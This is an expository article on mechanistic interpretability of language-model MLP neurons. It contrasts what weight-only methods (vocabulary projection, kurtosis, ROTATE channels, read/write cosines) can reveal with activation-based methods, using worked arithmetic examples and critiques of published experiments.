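# The limits of weight-only neuron analysis in language models, compared with activation-based methods

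## How a neuron computes and what can be learned from its weights or its activations

In weight-only neuron analysis, researchers study a single neuron in a language model using only the model's parameters, without running the model. In activation-based analysis, they run the model and record the neuron's output, or change it and measure the effect. Both belong to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal computations.

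A neuron's weights are stored in a file and are the same for every prompt, so a researcher can study them without first choosing a body of text. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) give two reasons for working this way: the choice of inputs can bias the result, and running a model over many inputs takes a lot of compute. We can see what the weights leave out by working through a neuron's arithmetic, which is short enough to do by hand.

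### From text to next-token scores

A language model works on tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or fragments with no clear meaning of their own. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of a tokenizer that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each token position has one running vector, called the residual stream. Each part of a layer takes the current vector as input ("reads from" the stream) and adds its own output to it ("writes to" the stream). The vector that leaves the last layer is therefore the original token vector plus everything the layers added.

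A layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer. Attention carries information between positions. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, the vector for "bat" may start with features of both sports and animals, and lose the animal ones if "baseball" appeared earlier in the text. The MLP layer then transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every possible next token a score, or logit, and the model then converts the scores into probabilities.

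The neurons discussed here are the hidden units of the MLP layers. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) counts 86,016 of them in six layers of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. That is 14,336 per layer, or about 459,000 in all 32 layers.

### The gated neuron

The original transformer, the design behind today's language models, used ReLU neurons, which each have one reading vector. A ReLU neuron takes the dot product of this vector with its input (multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results), then outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives the example of a neuron with weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 and inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, whose output is 0.67. For a neighbouring neuron with three negative weights, the dot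 product with the same inputs is about −3, so the output is zero. Because its output is never negative, a ReLU neuron can add varying amounts of its output vector to the residual stream but cannot subtract any.

Llama, Gemma, OLMo and many other recent models use gated neurons, which have two reading vectors. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, write what one such neuron adds to the residual stream as

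Swish(w_gate · x) (w_in · x) w_out

Here x is the residual stream vector that reaches the neuron. The neuron takes the dot product of x with its gate weights w_gate and with its input weights w_in. Its output weight vector is w_out, and the number that multiplies w_out is the neuron's activation. Swish is a smooth function similar to ReLU, defined as Swish(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)). It is close to z when z is large and positive, slightly below zero when z is moderately negative, and close to zero when z is very negative. Gemma uses GELU, a similar function, instead.

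In a toy model with a two-dimensional residual stream, suppose a neuron has w_gate = (1, 0) and w_in = (0, 1). Its gate weights select the first entry of the stream, and its input weights select the second.

| Input x | w_gate · x | Swish(w_gate · x) | w_in · x | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2 | 1.76 | 1 | +1.76 |
| (2, −1) | 2 | 1.76 | −1 | −1.76 |
| (−2, 1) | −2 | −0.24 | 1 | −0.24 |

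The neuron adds a large multiple of w_out to the stream on the first input, subtracts the same multiple on the second, and subtracts a small multiple on the third. The weights are the same in every row. A ReLU neuron with the single reading vector (1, 0) would have produced 2, 2 and 0.

Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, point out that reversing the signs of both w_in and w_out leaves a gated neuron's behaviour unchanged, since the two minus signs cancel. So a researcher cannot tell from the sign of w_out alone whether the neuron promotes or suppresses a token.

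### One factor that varies and one that does not

The residual stream is a sum, and the unembedding matrix acts on that sum linearly, so each neuron's output makes its own separate contribution to each token's score. Write a(x) for the neuron's activation and u_t for the unembedding vector of token t. The neuron adds a(x) w_out to the stream, and its direct contribution to the score of t is

a(x) × (w_out · u_t)

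The factor on the right is a product of weights, fixed once training ends. Calculating it for every token in the vocabulary is called vocabulary projection, a common weight-only method. The factor on the left, a(x), depends on the input. The reading weights determine how a(x) is computed from x, but only running the model on text produces the vectors x that the neuron receives. Suppose w_out · u_t is 0.5 for some token in the toy example. The neuron then changes that token's score by +0.88, −0.88 and −0.12 on the three inputs. A researcher with only the weights knows the 0.5 but not which of these changes is typical, or whether any of them ever occurs.

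Direct logit attribution computes the whole product for one component on one prompt. *MURANO* (2026), a software framework for interpretability experiments, lets researchers combine it with other standard techniques.

The word "direct" involves two simplifications. One concerns normalization, in which the model rescales the residual stream before its parts read from it and again before the unembedding matrix. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that, for a fixed input, this step is close to multiplying the stream by a single number, because researchers can fold the rest of it into neighbouring weights. That number depends on everything else in the stream, so it belongs with the input-dependent factor. It is the same for all tokens, so it does not change their order.

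The other, more serious simplification is that the identity describes only the direct path from the neuron to the scores and leaves out the neuron's effects through later layers. A neuron in an early layer adds its vector to a stream that thousands of later neurons and many attention heads process. It may change the prediction mostly through them, while its direct contribution stays near zero. The direct path may therefore be a small part of a neuron's effect in the first layer, though it is the only path in the last layer.

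### Methods that run the model

Four activation-based methods provide information that the weights alone do not. Recorded activations are the values a neuron produces as the model processes a body of text, usually stored with the passages that gave the largest values. Probing trains a small classifier to predict a property of the text, such as whether it is in German, from one or more activations. Ablation replaces an activation with zero, an average or a value from another input to see how the output changes. Activation patching copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another and measures how the output changes.

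These methods yield different kinds of evidence. In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze recorded the activations of every neuron in the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-7B on about 20 million tokens, which took roughly five days on a single graphics processor. This record shows when neurons are active, but a later layer may cancel what an active neuron wrote. Similarly, a probe may find information that the model does not use. In *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) accordingly rate the causal evidence from probing as weak and that from ablation and patching as strong. They class vocabulary projection as correlational. Ablation and patching take more computation, because each intervention typically needs its own run of the model.

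### Four questions about one neuron

The claim that a neuron "is about" something, such as the word "again", is ambiguous. It could describe what the neuron can respond to, what it writes, when it fires on real text, or what in the model's behaviour depends on it.

A neuron's weights are most useful for determining what activates it and what it writes. With w_gate and w_in, we can calculate the neuron's activation for any input vector and find the directions that raise or lower it. The neuron's output is always a multiple of w_out, but w_out alone doesn't determine the multiple's size or sign. Gerstner and Schütze's 2025 method compares a neuron's weight vectors with one another and needs no text. They present it as a complement to other methods, not a replacement.

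When a neuron fires depends on the input distribution, meaning the residual stream vectors that reach it on a given body of text. One neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B has an output vector close to the unembedding vector of "again". Gerstner and Schütze expected mostly positive activations based on its weights, but 67.7 per cent of the recorded activations combined a positive gate value with a negative input value, which makes the activation negative. A ReLU neuron is off when its output is zero, but a gated neuron's output is almost never exactly zero, so researchers have to decide how large an activation must be to count as firing, and whether negative activations count.

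Even a complete record of a neuron's activations does not show whether the model depends on that neuron. Shilov and colleagues found six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, in six different layers, that together promote words beginning with a vowel after the article "an". For 100 prompts, they switched off all the other MLP neurons in those layers, except four that are active on nearly everything. They then measured how far the model's predictions moved from the original ones, using KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. The divergence was 0.06 with all six neurons in place, 4.56 with none of them and 0.68 with only the strongest, so the strongest neuron can produce much of the effect alone. Yet when they removed only that neuron and kept the other five, the divergence stayed between 0.06 and 0.07 because the others compensated. Someone who knew what this neuron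 writes and how reliably it fires after "an" might well have predicted, wrongly for these prompts, that the model would falter without it.

### Neurons with several meanings

Each of these questions may have more than one answer. A polysemantic neuron responds to, or promotes, several unrelated things. Barez and colleagues set a stricter test, in which the neuron must activate strongly on two distinct concepts and intervening on those activations must alter the behaviour connected with each. Such neurons seem to be common by any definition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, cites an attempt to have GPT-4 write short explanations for about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2. The explanation accounted for more than half of the variation in a neuron's activation in only 5,203 cases, under 2 per cent. Some of the other neurons may have had one meaning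 that GPT-4 failed to put into words, so the figure is at best a rough guide to how many neurons are polysemantic.

The leading explanation is superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a direction in the model's vector space that stands for some property of the text. In two dimensions, only two directions can be at right angles, so a third feature must overlap with at least one of the others. If three features are 120 degrees apart, a neuron that reads along the first gives 1 for that feature and −0.5 for each of the other two. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for a very large number of directions that are almost at right angles, so the overlaps can be small, and they interfere little when few features are present at once. But if there are more features than neurons, some neurons must help represent more than one.

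Superposition remains a hypothesis about large language models. Barez and colleagues cite work in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons to give every feature its own. The forum post lists other possible explanations for polysemantic neurons. The features might be few and at right angles to one another but not lined up with the neurons, in which case rotating the space would separate them, which is impossible under superposition. The model might also represent some things in a way that does not correspond to directions. A reader of the post added that what looks like several concepts may be a single unfamiliar one. For example, a researcher who knew little thermodynamics might find a direction that tracks entropy, see it rise both when a system warms and when two gases mix, and conclude that it has two meanings.

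Polysemanticity makes the fixed factor harder to interpret because a polysemantic neuron writes the same vector, up to size and sign, whichever concept activates it. However, the size can help indicate which concept it was. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, even the neurons most strongly tied to one concept were polysemantic, but their activations for different concepts tended to fall in separate ranges with little overlap. This information is in a(x), so a study of the weights alone cannot find it.

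Many researchers have responded by abandoning the neuron as the unit of analysis and training sparse autoencoders, separate networks that re-express a model's activations as combinations of a few learned features. Neurons are still worth studying because Swish and ReLU act on each hidden unit separately, so the individual units are more than an arbitrary choice of axes. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that explanations built from plain MLP neurons need no more units than those built from sparse autoencoder features. On a standard test of subject–verb agreement, about a hundred neurons were enough to control the model's behavior.

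## Reading a neuron's weights as lists of tokens

In vocabulary projection, a researcher calculates the fixed factor w_out · u_t for every token, sorts the tokens by this score, and reads the top thirty or fifty and often the bottom ones too. Suppose w_out is (1, −2) in a model with a two-dimensional residual stream, and the unembedding vectors are (2, −1) for "coffee", (1, −1) for "tea" and (−1, 1) for "Monday". The scores are 4, 3 and −3, so a positive activation raises the logits of "coffee" and "tea" and lowers that of "Monday". A negative activation does the reverse, so both ends of the list matter for a gated neuron, whose activation can take either sign.

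### Where the method came from

The idea grew out of the logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist described in 2020. The logit lens multiplies the residual stream in the middle of the model by the unembedding matrix, skipping the remaining layers, to see what the model would predict at that point. Later that year, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, applied the same projection to the output vectors of single neurons in a 16-layer ReLU model trained on Wikipedia text. For each neuron, they found the training passage that activated it most and checked whether the top token in the neuron's projected list came next in the passage.

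In the lower ten layers, the token at the top of a neuron's list almost never matched the next word. From layer 11 upwards, the match rate rose to 3.5 per cent of neurons, against 0.0004 per cent for a random guess. The test is strict, since a near miss counts as a failure. Some neurons fit very well, though. One in layer 15 had "part" at the top of its list, and "part" was the next word in 92 per cent of the 50 passages that activated it most, as in "in large part".

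Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, used a looser test by checking whether the lists had any theme at all. Graduate students looked at the top 30 tokens for 160 output vectors from the Wikipedia model and 120 from GPT-2, and marked any pattern that at least four tokens shared. One GPT-2 list contained "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi". The students linked 55.1 per cent of the tokens to a pattern in the Wikipedia model and 37 per cent in GPT-2. For random vectors with the same mean and spread, the figures were 22.7 and 16 per cent. People evidently find some patterns in random lists too, though in the Wikipedia model those patterns consisted only of names. The group also used the lists to choose ten GPT-2 neurons to strengthen, which cut the toxicity of the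 model's text by almost half.

Both studies projected only output weights. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to reading weights and to attention. A neuron responds strongly when the residual stream points in the same direction as its reading vector, so the dot product of that vector with each token's embedding shows which tokens would activate the neuron most. GPT-2 uses one matrix both to embed tokens and to score them, so the same multiplication works for reading and output weights. When Dar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 to classify film reviews and projected the changes in its weights, they often got words like "amazing", "masterpiece" and "incompetence". These words appeared in the changes to the reading weights but not in the changes to the neurons' output weights.

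### Why the lists are better in later layers

A neuron's output goes straight to the unembedding matrix only in the last layer. In earlier layers, projection assumes that the vectors inside the model are in the same space as the output vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues call this assumption the method's primary limitation. A direction that the unembedding matrix maps to "coffee" may not represent "coffee" for a neuron in layer 3. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) warns that reading intermediate layers with the unembedding matrix can give unreliable results for this reason. The usual remedy is the tuned lens, which learns a separate translation into the output space for each layer. But the translation has to be learned from activations, so the analysis no longer relies on weights alone.

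Reading weights have a further problem in models with separate embedding and unembedding matrices. *Representational Capacity* (2026) compares each token's two vectors in such models and finds them largely orthogonal. Early neurons receive something close to the token embeddings, so a list made with the unembedding matrix could miss what activates them. Models like GPT-2 and Gemma 2 avoid this problem by using one matrix for both. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) indicates that sharing the matrix also pulls the embeddings towards the output side, which makes projection easier to defend in those models' early layers.

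The lists change with depth. In *Reader–Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (2026), a language model sorted the projected lists of 1,152 neurons from a 24-layer model. In the first eight layers, 68 per cent of the lists consisted of word parts and 29 per cent had no theme. In the last eight, word parts fell to 18 per cent, but 34 per cent still had no theme. The neurons were a selected set, so these shares may not hold for the whole model. A list without a theme may come from a neuron that mixes several concepts, or from one whose concept has no token of its own. As *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) points out, vocabulary projection reveals only concepts that fit in a single token.

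### Kurtosis as a sign of a single concept

Reading lists by eye is slow. The students in the 2022 study needed 8.5 minutes for each vector. A statistic called kurtosis offers a quick way to find the promising ones. It measures how much of a distribution's spread comes from a few extreme values:

Kurt(z) = average of ((z − μ) / σ)⁴ − 3

Here z is a neuron's score for a token, μ is the mean of its scores over all tokens, and σ is their standard deviation. The fourth power makes outliers count heavily, and subtracting 3 makes the kurtosis of a normal distribution zero. If ten tokens out of a thousand have a score of 1 and the rest have 0, the kurtosis is about 95, compared with −2 if half of them have a score of 1. Reversing the sign of w_out doesn't change kurtosis, but it reverses the sign of skewness, a related measure that uses the third power and is positive when the extreme scores are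 mostly high.

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, used these two measures to sort neurons. A neuron with high kurtosis and positive skewness promotes a small set of related tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050. If the skewness is negative, the neuron suppresses such a set, for example tokens containing an open parenthesis. Promoting neurons become steadily more common after the middle of the model, until the very end, where suppression neurons outnumber them. The pattern was nearly the same in five versions of GPT-2 medium trained from different random starting points, and also in the Pythia models. Recorded activations showed, as the token lists could not, that suppression neurons fire far more often when the next token is one of those they suppress. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these neurons fire when such a token is plausible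 but not certain, and so make the prediction less confident.

Avrahamy and colleagues go further and treat high kurtosis as a sign that a direction carries one coherent concept. They tested this partly on "concept vectors", neurons in Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B that earlier researchers had linked to particular concepts. The median concept vector had higher kurtosis than 90 per cent of random neurons from the same layers in Llama and 95 per cent in OLMo. The earlier researchers had chosen these neurons partly because their token lists were coherent, so this evidence is weaker than it looks. Avrahamy and colleagues also found, without relying on those neurons, that kurtosis in OLMo-2-7B was near zero before training and rose sharply early on, most of all in the middle and final layers, so it reflects something the model learned.

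Still, kurtosis measures only whether a neuron acts on few tokens. It would be just as high if the ten tokens in the example above were unrelated. Avrahamy and colleagues had a similar problem when they searched for high-kurtosis directions. The search often settled on "glitch tokens", which the model rarely saw in training and whose vectors have extreme lengths, so they had to exclude these tokens by hand.

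### ROTATE: splitting a neuron into channels

Most neurons have low kurtosis. Avrahamy and colleagues suspected that such a neuron might be a mixture of several high-kurtosis directions, and they built a method called ROTATE to separate them. It takes one weight vector w and searches for a vector v that points in a similar direction but has a more concentrated token list. The search minimizes

L = −λ log(1 + Kurt(vU)) + 1 − cos(w, v)

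where U is the unembedding matrix, so vU is the list of token scores for v. The first term rewards high kurtosis. The rest is a penalty that grows as v turns away from w. The constant λ sets the balance between the two, and without the penalty the search could drift to any concentrated direction, whether or not it had anything to do with the neuron.

ROTATE does not adjust v directly. It learns a vector h and reflects w in the plane at right angles to h, a step known as a Householder reflection:

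v = w − 2 (w · h / h · h) h

For example, with w = (3, 4) and h = (1, −1), the dot product w · h is −1 and h · h is 2, so v is (4, 3). The length stays at 5, and the cosine between w and v is 0.96. Despite the method's name, a reflection is not strictly a rotation. But one reflection can map a vector to any other of the same length, so the method searches over all directions. This explains why Avrahamy and colleagues saw no benefit from using two reflections, which make a true rotation.

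Each search finds one direction, called a vocabulary channel. To find the next, ROTATE masks the tokens with the most extreme scores in the channel, so that they no longer count towards kurtosis, and starts again from the original w. Without masking, repeated searches on the same neuron kept finding nearly the same channel. After twenty searches, the channels accounted for 78 per cent of the weight vector's length with masking and 19 per cent without it. The experiments used fifty searches per vector. Runs from different random starting points found similar channels, with an average cosine of 0.9 between matched pairs.

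For example, in neuron 9005 in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B, one channel of the gate weights has "until" at the top and another has "negative". The neuron activates positively on code with comparison and minus signs, and negatively on phrases like "it wasn't until 1817". Its output channels match this split. Some have positive skewness and contain words like "positive" and "negative", which the neuron promotes when its activation is positive. Others have negative skewness and contain "wasn't", "until" and "waiting". A negative activation flips the sign of these channels, so the neuron promotes their words instead. A single list from the whole output vector would mix these two functions.

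The search uses no text, but it may not take less compute than running the model. Searching one layer of Llama-3.1-8B takes about 6.7 hours on one H100 graphics processor, or about nine days for all 32 layers. Gerstner and Schütze's recording of the similar-sized OLMo-7B took five days, though the hardware may not be comparable.

### How well the channels match the neuron's behaviour

Avrahamy and colleagues tested 100 random neurons in each of four layers, two in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two in Gemma-2-2B-it. A language model wrote a short description of every channel. For the faithfulness test, a language model then wrote 40 sentences that fit the description and 40 unrelated ones. The channel passed if the matching sentences activated the neuron significantly more than the unrelated ones.

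For the completeness test, the researchers sampled 100 of the 1,000 passages of real text that activated each neuron most, and assigned each passage to the channel that best matched the residual stream at that point. A judge, also a language model, saw the passage with that channel's description and four descriptions from other neurons, and had to pick the right one. Guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time.

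For comparison, they used sparse autoencoders that other groups had trained on the residual stream. They took the 15 autoencoder features that best matched the neuron's weights, treated them as its channels, and wrote the descriptions in two ways. The table gives the better score in each case.

| Model and layer | Faithfulness, ROTATE | Faithfulness, autoencoder | Faithfulness, random | Completeness, ROTATE | Completeness, autoencoder |
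|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 18 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 55% | 44% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 22 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 49% | 41% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 4 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 55% | 42% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 60% | 49% |

ROTATE beat the autoencoder features in every comparison. The autoencoder features' faithfulness ranged from 0.33 to 0.49 across both kinds of description. However, the autoencoders were not designed to decompose neurons, and 15 features are less likely to cover a neuron's behaviour than 50 channels. ROTATE's scores are also modest in absolute terms, since more than half of the channels in Gemma failed the faithfulness test.

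Avrahamy and colleagues also tested a simpler weight-only method, which cut a neuron's ordinary projected list into blocks of 50 tokens and treated each block as a channel. On a small sample of Gemma neurons, these blocks scored 0.10 for faithfulness and 4 per cent for completeness, far worse than guessing. This suggests that ROTATE does more than divide the ordinary list into smaller pieces.

The researchers also removed single channels from the neuron. If v has length 1, subtracting (w · v) v from the gate weights w lowers the gate's dot product with an input x by (w · v)(v · x). The activation fell to near zero on passages assigned to the removed channel and stayed near its original value on the others. Removing a passage's assigned channel was bound to have an unusually large effect, because the researchers had assigned each passage to the channel with the largest v · x. The real finding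 is that the activation nearly vanished on those passages and was almost unaffected on the others, which the arithmetic did not guarantee.

For the output weights, they used a prompt that led the model to repeat each word it was given, replaced a word with w_out, and sampled the resulting text. Removing a channel made its tokens 87 to 90 per cent rarer, while removing a different channel made them 14 to 24 per cent more common on average, with wide variation between cases. These results show that a channel's tokens can be decoded from the weight vector and that removing the channel eliminates most of them. They do not show how much the model relies on that channel in ordinary text, where w_out never replaces a word.

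### Against descriptions from activating text

The strongest evidence for reading weights comes from a direct comparison with activation-based descriptions. The usual way to describe a neuron automatically is to collect the passages that activate it most and have a language model summarize them. For each of 150 neurons in layers 12, 18 and 22 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Avrahamy and colleagues combined the descriptions of 25 gate channels and 25 input-weight channels into a summary of at most 50 words, with separate summaries for positive and negative activations. They compared these summaries with descriptions from two other methods. MaxAct+VocabProj used the neuron's 20 most activating passages together with the ordinary projected lists of its two reading vectors. MaxAct++ used descriptions published by the research group Transluce, which had generated several candidates per neuron and kept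 the one that best predicted its activations.

A judge saw a passage that activated the neuron and two descriptions, and picked the one that better explained the activation. It judged each pair twice, with the order swapped, and a win counted only if both verdicts agreed. Overall, the ROTATE descriptions won two to three times as often as they lost. On the 100 most activating passages from the Pile, a large collection of mixed text, ROTATE and MaxAct+VocabProj were nearly tied. On passages ranked 100 to 500, ROTATE was clearly ahead of both rivals, winning 63 to 69 per cent of comparisons with MaxAct++. It also did well against MaxAct+VocabProj on FineWeb, a collection of web pages that neither description had used.

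Avrahamy and colleagues' explanation is that a description based on a neuron's most extreme activations fits those cases but may miss what the neuron does at moderate levels, while the weights contain every direction the neuron can respond to. If they're right, the weights have a real advantage over the most common kind of activation-based description, but the wins could have other explanations.

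The ROTATE descriptions also drew on text. The search for channels uses only weights, but the language model that described each channel was given the channel's top 50 tokens and up to five passages that activated it. Across 50 channels, that could come to 250 passages, against 20 for MaxAct+VocabProj. Because those passages came from the neuron's different channels, they would probably cover more of its behaviour than the 20 that activated it most strongly. The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of the channels from the benefit of the extra text.

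Another problem is that the judge's instructions favour descriptions that list many things. The judge was to choose a description if at least one of its themes explained the passage, and not to penalize it for covering other themes. In one case, the MaxAct+VocabProj description of a neuron in layer 22 mentioned sleep, snoring, waking up and some common function words. The ROTATE description covered sleep and dreaming, but also restarting, bursting, central locations, hanging, and code that filters arrays. The passage was C++ code for getting a host name, and ROTATE won. Every passage in the contest activated the neuron, so a description wasn't penalized for also fitting text that doesn't activate it. Three human annotators agreed with the judge about as well as with one another, but they followed the same instructions, so their agreement doesn't show whether the instructions were fair.

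A test that includes unrelated sentences gave a different result, although it evaluated ordinary projection, not ROTATE. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, sampled 2,560 neurons from the same Llama model. A description passed if sentences written to fit it activated the neuron more, on average, than unrelated ones. Descriptions from vocabulary projection passed 71.2 per cent of the time, those from activating passages 85.6 per cent, and Transluce's 89.8 per cent. Combining activating passages with projected tokens gave 86.7 per cent, hardly better than the passages alone. A second test measured whether a description matched the text the model generated when the researchers forced the neuron to a high value. Here the projected lists did better than the activating passages, as we would expect if the lists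 mainly describe a neuron's output.

### How far the results reach

Avrahamy and colleagues chose their main layers for their close alignment with the vocabulary. In their wider survey, completeness was lower in other layers. In Gemma, it was 56 and 60 per cent in the two chosen layers, but 37 to 44 per cent in layers 2, 8 and 24. In Llama, it was 49 and 55 per cent in the chosen layers, but 41 and 36 per cent in layers 4 and 8. Every score was above the 20 per cent expected from guessing, so the method works better than chance throughout the model, but the main results come from the layers where it works best. Faithfulness in Gemma hardly varied with depth.

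Most of those tests also used channels from the gate weights alone, because the gate value is mostly positive, which makes it easier to analyse. But the gate is only one factor in the activation, so a list of tokens for the gate only partly describes what activates the neuron. In the toy neuron of the previous section, the input (2, 0) opens the gate but produces an activation of zero. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) shows that when a gated neuron is strongly active, it is selective for roughly the sum of its two reading vectors if the activation is positive, and for roughly their difference if it is negative.

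It is also uncertain whether a channel's tokens come from the neuron. In a sample of 20 Gemma neurons, 97.1 per cent of the channels' top tokens were outside the top 200 of the neuron's ordinary projected list, and their median rank was 122,302 out of 256,000. Avrahamy and colleagues conclude that ROTATE reaches tokens that ordinary projection misses. But that median is close to the middle of the list, about where tokens picked at random would fall. The penalty in the loss discourages the search from adding directions that w does not contain, but doesn't forbid it, so some of the tokens may come from the search itself. The search can't have simply invented the channels, because the 2.9 per cent of tokens inside the top 200 is about 37 times the share expected by chance, and the faithfulness scores are well above those for random channels. Only running the model could establish which channels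 described the neuron's behaviour.

According to the paper's appendix on limitations, ROTATE searches only for features aligned with the vocabulary. It therefore misses neurons that track a token's position in the text or adjust the model's confidence, whose output may have little effect on any particular token.

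## Comparing what a neuron reads with what it writes

Another weight-only method compares a gated neuron's gate, input and output weights with one another, without using the vocabulary. This comparison is possible in any layer because all three are vectors in the space of the residual stream. The neuron can add more of what it detects if its output weights point the same way as its input weights, or remove what it detects if they point the opposite way.

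*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* reported this comparison for GPT-2, whose neurons have only one reading vector, but did not interpret the results. In 2025, Gerstner and Schütze extended it to gated neurons by calculating three cosines for each neuron: cos(w_gate, w_in), cos(w_gate, w_out) and cos(w_in, w_out). The cosine of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

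### Which signs carry meaning

Some of these cosines have arbitrary signs, because reversing both w_in and w_out doesn't change what a gated neuron does. Suppose w_gate is (1, 0), w_in is (0.6, 0.8) and w_out is (0.8, 0.6). Then cos(w_gate, w_in) is 0.6, cos(w_gate, w_out) is 0.8 and cos(w_in, w_out) is 0.96. If we reverse w_in and w_out, the first two cosines become −0.6 and −0.8, because each involves one reversed vector, while the third stays at 0.96 because it involves both. Gerstner and Schütze therefore use the sign of cos(w_in, w_out) but only the size of cos(w_gate, w_out).

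*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which adds "John" to the residual stream in prompts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it adds the negative of its stored output vector.

To separate prediction neurons from suppression neurons, Gerstner and Schütze guess the usual sign of a neuron's activation from cos(w_gate, w_in), since two similar reading vectors should mostly give dot products of the same sign. They call this guess "not very trustworthy", and it was wrong for the "again" neuron in OLMo-7B.

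### The six classes

The classes depend on whether cos(w_in, w_out) is above 0.5, below −0.5 or in between, and on whether the absolute value of cos(w_gate, w_out) is above 0.5. The table uses the word "review" as its concept throughout, along with a second direction, "verb", which is present when the next token is likely to be a verb. The effects assume that the gate is open.

| Class | cos(w_in, w_out) | Size of cos(w_gate, w_out) | Gate reads | Input weights read | Effect on the stream |
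|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | above 0.5 | above 0.5 | "review" | "review" | adds "review" where it is already present |
| Depletion | below −0.5 | above 0.5 | "review" | "review" | removes "review" where it is present |
| Conditional enrichment | above 0.5 | below 0.5 | "verb" | "review" | adds to "review", but only if a verb is likely |
| Conditional depletion | below −0.5 | below 0.5 | "verb" | "review" | removes "review", but only if a verb is likely |
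| Proportional change | −0.5 to 0.5 | above 0.5 | "review" | "verb" | adds "review" if a verb is likely, removes it if not |
| Orthogonal output | −0.5 to 0.5 | below 0.5 | "verb" | "review" | writes something else, such as "blue" |

Gerstner and Schütze call the first five classes input manipulators because these neurons write to a direction they also read. A conditional enrichment neuron can strengthen evidence either for or against a concept. For example, let the first entry of a two-dimensional stream stand for "verb" and the second for "review", with w_gate = (1, 0) and w_in = w_out = (0, 1). If we ignore normalization, the input (1, 2) gives an activation of 0.73 × 2 = 1.46, which raises the "review" entry from 2 to 3.46. The input (1, −2) gives −1.46, which lowers that entry from −2 to −3.46 and so strengthens the evidence against "review".

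In these idealized cases, two of the cosines determine the third, but this need not hold for real neurons. If w_gate and w_in are at right angles and w_out lies halfway between them, w_out has a cosine of 0.71 with each. The neuron then counts as an enrichment neuron even though it reads two different directions. Gerstner and Schütze call such neurons "atypical". In OLMo-7B, 236 of the 260 enrichment neurons are atypical, as are 604 of the 847 depletion neurons. Therefore, only 24 of the model's 352,256 neurons simply read one direction and write it back.

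### How similar is 0.5?

Two random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost at right angles. Rotate the space so that the first vector lies along the first axis, and scale the second vector to length 1. Their cosine is now the second vector's first entry. The squares of its d entries add up to 1 and all have the same average, so each averages 1/d. The typical size of the cosine is therefore 1/√d. In OLMo-7B's 4,096-dimensional stream, this is 1/64, or about 0.016. The threshold of 0.5 is 32 times as large, so a neuron would practically never pass it by chance.

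Missing the threshold is much weaker evidence than passing it. A cosine of 0.4 counts as "approximately zero" in this scheme, yet it is still about 26 times the random level. The neuron that Gerstner and Schütze chose to illustrate orthogonal output has a cosine of −0.41 between its gate and output weights. In their plot of all neurons' cosines, the orthogonal output neurons often belonged to clusters centred above or below zero, rather than clustering around it. The class is better understood as everything that missed the threshold. A tiny change in weights can move a neuron near the boundary into another class. One of the case-study neurons is an enrichment neuron because its gate–output cosine is 0.505, and another is a conditional depletion neuron because the absolute value of its gate–output cosine is 0.499.

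Random directions are also a weak baseline, because trained vectors might resemble one another even if they belong to different neurons. *Reader–Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* describes a stricter test, which keeps a model's own reading and output vectors but shuffles which output vector goes with which neuron. Each pairing is scored by how closely the layer's reading and writing directions match, which requires running the model on text. In each model the researchers had trained, the real pairing scored higher than all 999 shuffled versions.

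Another experiment shuffled the output vectors among the neurons of a small ungated model partway through training, then resumed training. The neurons' output vectors partly returned towards those they would have had without the shuffle, reaching cosines of 0.2 to 0.6, while their reading vectors barely moved. The model's prediction error returned almost exactly to normal, except when the shuffle came late. Training evidently shapes the relation between what a neuron reads and what it writes, but the model can do equally well with different pairings of reading and output vectors.

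### What twelve models have in common

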